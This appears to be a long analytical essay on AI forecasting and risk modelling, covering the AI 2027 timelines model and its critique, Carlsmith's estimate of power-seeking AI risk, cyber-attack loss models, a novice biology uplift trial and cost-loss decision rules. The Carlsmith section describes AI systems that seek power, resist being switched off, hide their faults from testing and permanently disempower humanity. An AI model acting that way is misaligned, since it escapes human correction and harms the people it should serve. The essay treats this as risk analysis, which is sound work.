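A reader of Alexander's review suggested another explanation in the comments on Astral Codex Ten: social pressure may have already determined roughly what date would sound reasonable, and if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date about the same. Alexander answered that only one suitable study existed, so she had little freedom to choose a different rate. The reader pointed out that Cotra later shortened her timelines by making about five other changes. Those changes show that reasonable versions of the model could have produced earlier dates, though they don't show that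 social pressure influenced her.

Alexander also reports that John Crox put newer figures into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got a date of 2030 for transformative AI. That date fits what many forecasters now expect, but it can't yet be checked against the outcome because nobody has built transformative AI.

### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which a fictional company automates programming in March 2027 and builds superintelligent AI by the end of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo was the lead author, and Scott Alexander helped write it. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

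In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, described a trade-off between plausibility and detail. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thought it valuable to work through a specific hypothesis even if it was unlikely. The story was therefore not meant to be the most probable future in every detail. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030.

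The group supported the story with several technical supplements. One of them forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version of this forecast extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes for the best system when the forecast began. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while his co-forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, guessed six weeks.

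The forecasters also had to choose the shape of the trend. They gave a 45 per cent probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, and 45 per cent to a curve in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. They gave the remaining 10 per cent to slower growth than exponential.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The accelerating curve has a surprising property. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 0.9 × 4.5, or 4.05 months, and the third takes 0.9² × 4.5, or about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is

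4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The horizon doubles infinitely many times before then. Solving for n gives the horizon after t months:

horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58).

| Months from the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
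| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 160 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 260 hours | Infinite |

The starting horizon doesn't affect when the curve reaches infinity. If the horizon started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would still be less than a second after 42 months, but would become infinite three months later.

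The forecasters' disagreement about the threshold also matters much less on the accelerating curve. Lifland's threshold is a time horizon 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours. AI would reach Lifland's threshold 28 months after Jurkovic's if the doubling time were constant, but less than 8 months after it on the accelerating curve.

In the model, AI systems also sped up AI research as they improved, so even the "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially in calendar time.

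### What the critic found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. Titotal accepted that a curve that becomes infinite might still be a fair approximation over a short period, since the model only uses it until the horizon reaches the threshold. But titotal thought such an odd curve needed a good justification, and that the supplement gave almost none. The forecasters had also assumed that each doubling takes exactly 10 per cent less time than the last, without allowing for any uncertainty, although the date depends heavily on that figure. At 5 per cent, the curve would reach infinity in 90 months instead of 45.

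METR's data gave no reason to prefer the curve that reaches infinity, in which each doubling takes about 8 per cent less time than the last. titotal fitted that curve and a more gently accelerating one, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 available points, and could hardly see any difference between the fits. Yet by 2030 the first curve predicted an infinite time horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

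titotal also criticised the more complicated version of the forecast, which the authors preferred. The supplement fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, to estimate when AI would match the best human. titotal found that the simulation used dates Lifland and Jurkovic had entered themselves instead of the result of this fit. The fit gave an 80 per cent range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

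titotal at first called this a falsehood and said that the write-up left the entered dates out. In fact they were in one of its tables, and titotal apologised and withdrew the charge, while maintaining that the text implied that the fitted curve fed into the simulation.

A graph in *AI 2027* caused similar confusion. It showed a smooth curve running through METR's data to the superhuman coder milestone, and Kokotajlo and Alexander later presented new results as weak evidence for that curve. But the timelines model had not produced the curve. Lifland confirmed it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast.

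### What the authors changed and what they defended

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes that the project had argued poorly for the accelerating curve, that the RE-Bench step had little purpose, and that the graph should have used a real output of the model. The project had offered payments for finding errors, and gave $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson.

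The most important error concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland put the speed-up at 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times once a superhuman coder existed. Halfway between, the code used the geometric mean of these numbers:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.1.

Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which represents research without AI:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9.

titotal had exposed the problem by running the formula backwards. For 2022 it gave a speed of about 0.6, as if the AI tools of the time had made researchers much slower. Fixing this moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. All the corrections together moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler version with Lifland's estimates, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 per cent to 30.

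The authors reasonably call this sort of revision normal in a young field and note that 30 per cent is still a serious possibility. But the median moved by 27 months without any development in AI to cause it, which suggests that readers should have treated the original date as very provisional.

The authors kept the accelerating curve and now think they should have given it a weight of more than 45 per cent. Their main argument follows from the definition of a time horizon. An AI system that can do every task people can do, however long, with at least 80 per cent reliability has an infinite 80% horizon by definition. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if anyone ever builds such a system, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential.

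They add that long projects depend mostly on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. An AI system that can manage a one-year project may need to learn little more to manage a two-year one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require a lot of new specialised knowledge.

The argument from infinity is sound, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. The authors accept that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before it reaches infinity, though they think this unlikely. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard different doublings would be, then working out what his estimates implied. One comparison implied that each doubling takes 7 per cent less effort than the last, and another implied 30 per cent. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and effective computation grows steadily, growth reaches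 infinity in 64 months at 7 per cent and in 15 months at 30 per cent. He treated neither figure as strong evidence and settled on 8 per cent for the next model.

The reply to the nanosecond objection is better. In the model, the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI systems are, not on the date. If the horizon today were 15 nanoseconds, the model would assume much slower doublings, and the doubling time would fall to 4.5 months only when the horizon reached 15 minutes. On that assumption, getting there would take about 160 years. This removes the absurdity, although the forecast still depends almost entirely on how fast the horizon is doubling now and how quickly that rate changes.

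Once the forecasters had fixed the error in the code, the accelerating curve also fitted the past fairly well. They say this was partly luck, because they had never checked the fit before publishing. They also don't want to give such checks too much weight, because METR's early data are sparse and noisy. Their caution is reasonable, but it means the choice of curve depends mainly on conceptual arguments.

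### Acting on a flawed model

At the end of the critique, titotal accepted rough models as an intellectual exercise but said people should not base life decisions on them. In titotal's view, a model used for decisions should have a strong conceptual justification or a record of fitting existing data, and this one had neither. Instead, titotal advised people to make plans that work under extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would turn out very badly if the forecast were wrong.

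A writer on AI governance accepted most of the technical criticism but rejected this conclusion. She had tried the code herself and set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero. But people who ignore every AI forecast and stay in their jobs are also betting on a model, an unstated one in which AI changes little during their careers. Most people do almost nothing about AI, so she thought titotal was worrying about the wrong group. She thought the reactions to *AI 2027* that she found, such as saving less or delaying having children for a few years, were reasonable precautions that would do no lasting damage.

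She also doubted that robust plans always exist. A person who expects very powerful AI within a few years might take a job in government now, while one who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade becoming an expert. Someone who tries to prepare for both possibilities may not prepare well for either.

The AI Futures Project makes the same point with the example of law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. A student who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will overtake lawyers before she graduates might still enrol. If she refuses to give a number and enrols as usual, she is in effect assuming that such AI is far away.

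An explicit model does not always improve a forecast, even though nobody can avoid betting on the future. Precise-looking results can make a student more confident in a guess than she would have been without them. The best argument for an explicit model is that other people can correct it. titotal could find an error of nine months in the *AI 2027* forecast because the authors had published their code, which would have been impossible with a hunch. Most readers never looked at the code, though, and could not allow for its faults. The authors have since added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

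Part of this dispute is about whether longer tasks will become easier for AI to master, which future measurements could settle. The authors and titotal disagree less about the existing evidence than their tone suggests, since the authors liked titotal's demonstration that many different curves fit the data and said it could have appeared on their own blog.

The remaining disagreement is about which standard to judge the model by. titotal compared it with models in physics, while its authors compared it with unaided intuition and challenged others to produce something better. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by the blogger Zvi, praised the substance of titotal's critique but objected to its calling the model "bad". A model can be bad by the standards of physics and still be the best one available, but as Thompson and Smith point out, even the best available model may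 be too poor to use. Whether this model is good enough to use depends on the decision. It gives a student some reason to ask whether her plans would still work if very capable AI arrived early, but no good reason to choose between preparing for 2027 and preparing for 2029.

### How the forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* contained many checkable predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated how fast each predicted quantity had moved compared with its pace in the story.

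| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace when averaged over categories. The average over individual predictions was 75 per cent, but nearly half of those predictions were about computing power, so the authors preferred the lower figure.

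The grade for the time-horizon forecast depends on whether the disputed graph counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, which would make the forecast almost exactly right. But it grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error of its own, so measured against that curve the forecast was much too fast.

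The lowest grade, for how much AI speeds up AI research, is hard to interpret. One of the graders explained in an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was so low mostly because the authors had revised their estimate of the absolute size of the speed-up, not of how fast it was growing. METR's trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, came out after *AI 2027* and led them to lower their estimate for early 2025.

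Other forecasters erred in both directions. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, expecting 88 per cent when the best system reached 81. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

Individual predictions were often much worse. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* judges that forecast mostly false. Another forecaster claimed that a certain type of OpenAI model would probably solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and the same review marks that claim false.

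Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record before *AI 2027*. In 2021 he described how he thought AI would develop over the next five years, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right. The exceptions include American limits on chip exports to China, which he expected in 2024 but which came in 2022, and a wave of AI propaganda that didn't arrive. This record is a reason to take his judgement seriously. It is weaker evidence for the timelines model, which did not exist in 2021, and people pay more attention to forecasters whose earlier guesses turned out well.

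### The newer models

The forecasters' own timelines lengthened during 2025 and then shortened. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone, slightly easier than the superhuman coder, is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

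In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". It isn't clear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and the result depends heavily on the disputed acceleration. The project therefore added forecasts based on company revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers.

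The simplest uplift model assumes that the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the extra part doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The extra part then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months,

or until about May 2028. This avoids the curve that reaches infinity, but the current value is very uncertain. If uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the wait is 44 months. If it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the wait is 13. Kokotajlo suspects that employees overestimate their uplift, and the developers in METR's trial certainly judged it badly.

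Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the arrival of an automated coder, which Kokotajlo counts as some reason for confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were more independent. The same people chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing their estimates, with one exception, but admit that they may have been unconsciously biased. The methods also share a model of how computing power and AI research will grow. Each method only sets the level of capability at which an automated coder arrives, and the shared model then gives the date, so an error in that model would affect all three forecasts.

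They also raised their estimate of actual progress to between 70 and 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. The higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that progress accelerated, because they had dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also made explicit that their forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date won't count against the model if a government slows AI down. That is a legitimate domain assumption, but it makes the forecasts harder to test, because people will have to judge whether a slowdown caused the miss.

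### What a year or two of success can show

A short record can eliminate some forecasts. titotal drew six curves that someone might defend with the data available in 2025. Two reached at least one forecaster's threshold for a superhuman coder by mid-2026. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project still placed even the easier milestone in the future, so those two were too fast. The other four ranged from reaching a superhuman coder in 2027 to never reaching one.

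It is much harder to tell whether growth is accelerating. After 12 months the two curves in the table differ by a factor of only 1.2, while METR's estimates for a single system can easily be off by a factor of two. After 24 months the curves differ by a factor of nearly four, which would be easier to detect. But an exponential curve with a doubling time of 3.3 months would also reach 38 hours by then. To distinguish that curve from the accelerating one, researchers would need accurate measurements along the way, and METR has too few long tasks to provide them.

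A correct forecast of the horizon wouldn't show that the forecasters had chosen the right threshold. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about when very capable AI will arrive, because one of them thinks the benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Their score forecasts will be equally accurate, so checking the scores can't show who is right about the timing.

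The later events in *AI 2027* depend most on AI's effect on the speed of AI research, which is also the part of the model that past data constrain least. That effect has so far been small and uncertain, so a model that leaves it out may fit the record just as well as one that includes it. Haavelmo would have said that the effect has a large potential influence but has had little factual influence, like hills in tests on a flat road. Kokotajlo and Lifland seem to accept this limit. When they graded their predictions in February 2026, they expected that even at the end of the year it would be hard to tell with much confidence whether the rapid progress they had described for 2027 was about to begin.

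## Models of the risks from AI

People have to decide what to do about very capable AI without knowing when it will arrive. A company has to choose whether to release an AI system, and a government has to choose whether to require tests first. Models of AI risk are meant to help with such choices, so an inaccurate model can be good enough if a more accurate one would lead to the same decision.

### How likely is likely enough?

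Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this, which Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain with Aesop's fable. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid, and p the probability of that loss if nobody acts. Doing nothing costs pL on average and acting costs C, so it is worth acting when

p > C ÷ L.

In the example, six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to the hillside, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. A warning therefore costs $60 (C), and the loss it could prevent is $600 (L). C ÷ L is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent. He would be right to do so even if as many as nine in ten of his warnings were false.

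Suppose a company is about to release an AI model that criminals might use in an attack costing £1 billion. Its advisers put the probability of the attack anywhere from 1 to 40 per cent. If two more weeks of security work would prevent the attack and cost £2 million, the work is worth doing at any probability above 0.2 per cent, so every adviser should favour it. If the only way to prevent the attack is to delay the release for a year, at a cost of £200 million, the delay is worthwhile only if the probability is above 20 per cent, so the advisers would disagree about whether to delay.

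The rule also shows what a more accurate model would be worth. Suppose 1 per cent and 40 per cent are equally likely to be right. The average is 20.5 per cent, so the company should narrowly prefer to pay £200 million for the delay. If it could find out which figure was right, it would delay only if the risk was 40 per cent, and accept an average loss of £10 million if it was 1 per cent. Its average cost would fall to £105 million, so the information would be worth £95 million. The same information would be worth nothing for the decision about two weeks of security work.

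People need a probability to use the rule, so it doesn't help someone who knows only that an attack is a real possibility. The rule also compares average losses, which suits a village that will face many wolves. People may reasonably act at a lower probability when they couldn't recover from a single loss.

### Carlsmith's six claims

Some researchers fear a loss of that kind from AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take control from humanity by 2070. He then worked at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra made her forecast. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Such a system might seek money, computers or protection from being switched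 off, because these would help it achieve almost any goal.

He divided the argument into six claims and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Claim, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
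| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found the claim about difficulty especially hard to judge. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many faults before release, but thought some systems might hide theirs and some companies might knowingly take the risk.

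In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10 per cent, but in the note he added to the report he didn't say which of the six figures he had changed. Doubling the probability that damage grows into disempowerment, from 40 to 80 per cent, would give about 10 per cent, and so would treating it as certain that people can build such systems and will want to. The first change would be a reason to find better ways to contain a failure, while the second would make it more urgent to prevent one.

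The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. Companies already sell AI agents that make plans and carry them out, so the incentive to build such systems is much less doubtful than in 2021. But raising the probability of that incentive to 100 per cent, with the other probabilities unchanged, would increase the original product only from 5.1 to 6.4 per cent. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns how AI systems will behave and whether people can correct them.

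*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) later matched its claims to Carlsmith's. It separated the claim that some AI systems will develop goals that conflict with people's from the claim that such systems will seek power. This makes the argument easier to investigate, because researchers can look for conflicting goals in systems that have no chance of taking control.

### Does splitting a claim lower the answer?

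Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple stage fallacy" for a common fault in arguments that multiply the probabilities of a series of claims. People are reluctant to call any claim nearly certain, so adding claims tends to lower the overall probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 90 per cent will give a 10-step argument a probability of at most 35 per cent, and a 20-step argument at most 12 per cent, even if every step is obvious.

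People may also forget to update on the earlier steps. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems are hard to control. If they are, each of three bad events has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and if they aren't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Taken alone, each event has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying these figures gives 12.5 per cent. But once the first event has happened, AI systems are probably hard to control, so the others become much more likely. The correct answer is

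0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5 per cent.

A third problem is that the conclusion can be true even if one of the claims is false. For example, people might build a power-seeking system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so.

Carlsmith raised all three problems himself. To test the effect of splitting, he reduced the argument to three claims with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. He admitted that this is weak evidence, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six claims and had tried to make the two versions agree. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that didn't fit his claims.

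His best reply is that a short argument can hide steps, even if a long one can exaggerate them. Some events require many things to go wrong, and someone who guesses the final probability directly may overlook that. Splitting the argument also lets critics say which step they reject, much as the published code behind *AI 2027* let critics find its errors. The objection therefore shows that the product of the probabilities may be too low, not that a single guess would be more accurate.

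When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for every claim, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. An argument this unstable can support precautions that are minor compared with the loss, but it can't settle whether to take very burdensome ones.

### A model of cyber attacks

Nobody has records of AI takeovers to check Carlsmith's figures against, but criminals attack computers every day. In principle, this makes the misuse of AI in cyber attacks easier to model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of such attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each specifies an attacker, a target and a method, and calculates

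yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

To estimate the chance that a cyberattack succeeds, some modellers divide it into stages, such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. They assume the attacker must succeed at every stage, so they multiply the probabilities. A little help at each stage can therefore make a large difference. If AI raised the chance of success from 80 to 85 per cent at each of eight stages, the chance of completing the attack would rise from 17 to 27 per cent.

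The researchers begin with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. One baseline covers small criminal groups that attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Nobody has counted these groups, so the researchers estimated their number in steps.

| Step | Where the figure comes from | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that rent ransomware | Assumed, using one large service that once had 193 such customers as a guide | 700 |
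| About a third have roughly ten members and moderate skill | Assumed | 200 |
| 40% attack companies of this size | Judged from several industry reports | 80 |
| 40% both lock files and steal data | Taken from the source that was easiest to use, among several that disagree | 32 |
| 29% get in through software flaws | An industry survey | About 10 |

They put the plausible range at 1 to 40 groups and estimated that each group makes 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. The most likely values give 2,000 attempts a year in total, but the total could be as low as 75 or as high as 20,000 if both values are at the ends of their ranges.

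### What the benchmarks measure and what the experts guess

Murray and colleagues then estimated how AI changes each number. They used scores from the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 real software flaws. They described a task to nine cybersecurity experts and asked, for example, how often a ransomware group would succeed with an AI system that could solve the task. Each expert gave a best guess and a range, discussed the estimates with the others, and gave a final answer.

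This took so much work that the human experts covered only the ransomware model for smaller companies. For the other eight models, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible results. A computer then drew a random value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to produce a spread of possible losses.

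The benchmark scores are measured, but the link between a score and the success of a crime is a judgement, and the researchers acknowledge that no objective data establish it. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. Agreement between the two would not have proved much, since the real effect is unknown.

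In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected loss. The largest increase was for phishing, but that result is based on some of the least relevant measurements. The researchers found no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so they used tests of technical hacking instead.

In the other two models, AI reduced the risk, apparently in part because of how the simulated experts stated their uncertainty. For quantities, the model calculates an average as

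(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

A range of 1 to 40 attackers with a most likely value of 10 has an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the range to 8 to 12, the average falls to 10. The risk drops by a quarter, although nobody has given any reason to expect fewer attackers.

The models also leave out new defences that companies might adopt, and assume that criminals can get past an AI system's safeguards. Both choices make the risk look higher, while the simulated experts' caution makes it look lower, so a user can't treat the results as a safe upper limit. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest using them to set priorities. But even a ranking is reliable only if the errors affect all nine models in similar ways, and the narrowed ranges affected them differently.

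So far, these models have been most useful for showing where better data would help. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same method to cyber attacks and biological weapons, and calibrates its cyber model with public records of incidents and tests on simulated networks. But risk assessment in general still depends heavily on judgement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists its main sources as safety tests, incident monitoring, and the opinions of experts and institutions.

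### Thresholds without probabilities

AI companies have usually relied on simpler rules, under which a test result above some level triggers extra safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects numerical examples. The AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. Meta's covered software flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. In an early framework, OpenAI suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but the company later dropped that figure. xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

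None of these thresholds gives both terms that the decision rule needs. xAI's figure gives the size of a loss but not its probability. The others describe what an AI system can do, and someone still has to estimate how much harm would follow. If attacks become ten times cheaper, criminals might launch ten times as many, or they might launch hardly any more because they are short of skilled people or afraid of arrest. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore proposes basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm. Expected harm is the right quantity for the decision, but calculating it requires all the doubtful estimates that a capability threshold avoids.

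### Exam questions and laboratory work

The same choice between a convenient measure and a relevant one arises in biology. Language models outperform experts on written tests about laboratory procedures, and some researchers fear that the models could coach beginners who want to make a dangerous virus. But written tests don't measure whether a beginner could follow the advice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the best language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

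| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Rate the researchers had planned for, core sequence | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate that specialists and skilled forecasters predicted, core sequence | 27% | 12% |

The difference between 5.2 and 6.6 per cent could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far worse than expected, and the specialists and forecasters had wrongly predicted that language models would more than double the success rate. This is a reason to be cautious about using expert estimates in risk models.

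Several things may explain the gap between results on the written tests and in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a laboratory technique after watching it than after reading about it.

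Too few people finished the core sequence for the trial to rule out that language models helped. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The group with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is useful for a decision that depends on whether the models triple a novice's chances, but not for one that depends on whether they raise those chances by 50 per cent.

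The trial's users and setting were much more realistic than those of a written test, but it was still a simplified model. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. The trial also went out of date quickly, because OpenAI and Anthropic released new models before the eight weeks were over. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

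### A simulated company network

Cyber security researchers can make a test more realistic without recruiting many participants. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the task as stealing sensitive data from a protected database by completing 32 steps across several machines. The evaluators divide the steps into nine milestones and score an AI system by how far it gets.

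Cybench's separate puzzles can't show whether a system can do this. If a system succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time and can't retry a failed step, it will complete all 32 steps only 19 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent a step, it will complete them 72 per cent of the time. A small difference in puzzle scores can therefore mean a large difference in what a system can do to a network.

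The simulation's milestones record how far an attacker gets, but not whether anyone would have noticed. Real companies often have staff and software that watch for intruders and can disconnect a machine before the attacker reaches the database. If these defences had a 5 per cent chance of detecting and stopping each step, a system that always finished the simulated attack would finish only 19 per cent of its attacks on the company.

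A failure in the simulation can also mislead. The evaluators give each system five attempts. A system that succeeds 30 per cent of the time will still fail all five about one time in six, while a criminal using it might try hundreds of companies. The evaluators let each system process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. With a lower limit, they might miss what a patient attacker could do.

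### When a cautious test is good enough

A test that is easier than real life can still be useful if an AI system fails it. A system that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to coach a novice through it, and one that can't break into an unguarded network is unlikely to break into a guarded one. The company testing the system may then not need to run an expensive trial.

This works only if the test is easier in every respect that matters. For example, a system may fail to break into a simulated network that has no employees to deceive, but still help a criminal who gets into a real one by sending convincing emails. The evaluators must also have made a serious effort to get the system to succeed.

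If the system passes an easy test, we can conclude much less, and acting on the result may mean responding to a false alarm. How much a false alarm matters depends on the cost of acting. In a guide to checking forecasts, CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, calculates the total cost of a warning system as C for every warning, true or false, plus L for every disaster without a warning.

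Suppose that 5 of 100 AI models would each cause a £1 billion disaster without extra safeguards. A cheap, cautious test flags all 5, but also 40 harmless models. A more realistic trial flags 4 of the 5 and only 5 harmless models. If we ignore the cost of testing, the totals are as follows.

| Policy | Safeguards cost £20 million a model | Safeguards cost £200 million a model |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the cheap test | £0.9 billion | £9 billion |
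| Follow the realistic trial | £1.2 billion | £2.8 billion |
| Protect every model | £2 billion | £20 billion |
| Protect none | £5 billion | £5 billion |

The cheap test is the best choice when safeguards are cheap, but following it is worse than doing nothing when they are expensive. Both results follow from the decision rule. Only 5 of the 45 flagged models, or 11 per cent, are dangerous, which is well above the 2 per cent threshold for cheap safeguards (first column) but well below the 20 per cent threshold for expensive ones (second column).

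A company can also use both tests, giving the cheap one to every model and the realistic one only to those the first test flags. It then has to decide what to do while it waits for the second result. In *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, Jewson, Scher and Messori extend the cost-loss rule to this problem for users of weather forecasts. Waiting is attractive if little can go wrong in the meantime, but a company that releases an AI model widely may be unable to take it back. In that case, it makes sense to apply temporary safeguards at once and remove them if the realistic test is reassuring.

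False alarms have another cost, which is that people stop listening. Roulston and Smith worked out what this does to the best threshold for issuing a warning. Suppose that forecast probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, acting costs almost nothing, and forecasters warn whenever the probability is above w. If everyone obeyed, they should warn at almost any probability. But if the share of people who obey is also w, because fewer warnings are false when the threshold is high, the losses avoided are proportional to

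w × (1 − w²),

which is largest when w is about 58 per cent. At the time, the UK's Met Office used a threshold of 60 per cent for early warnings of severe weather.

That result gives little support for waiting until an AI disaster looks probable. When the researchers made high-probability forecasts rare and users very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduced the average cost by less than 5 per cent. These users ignored all but the most confident warnings, which were rare.

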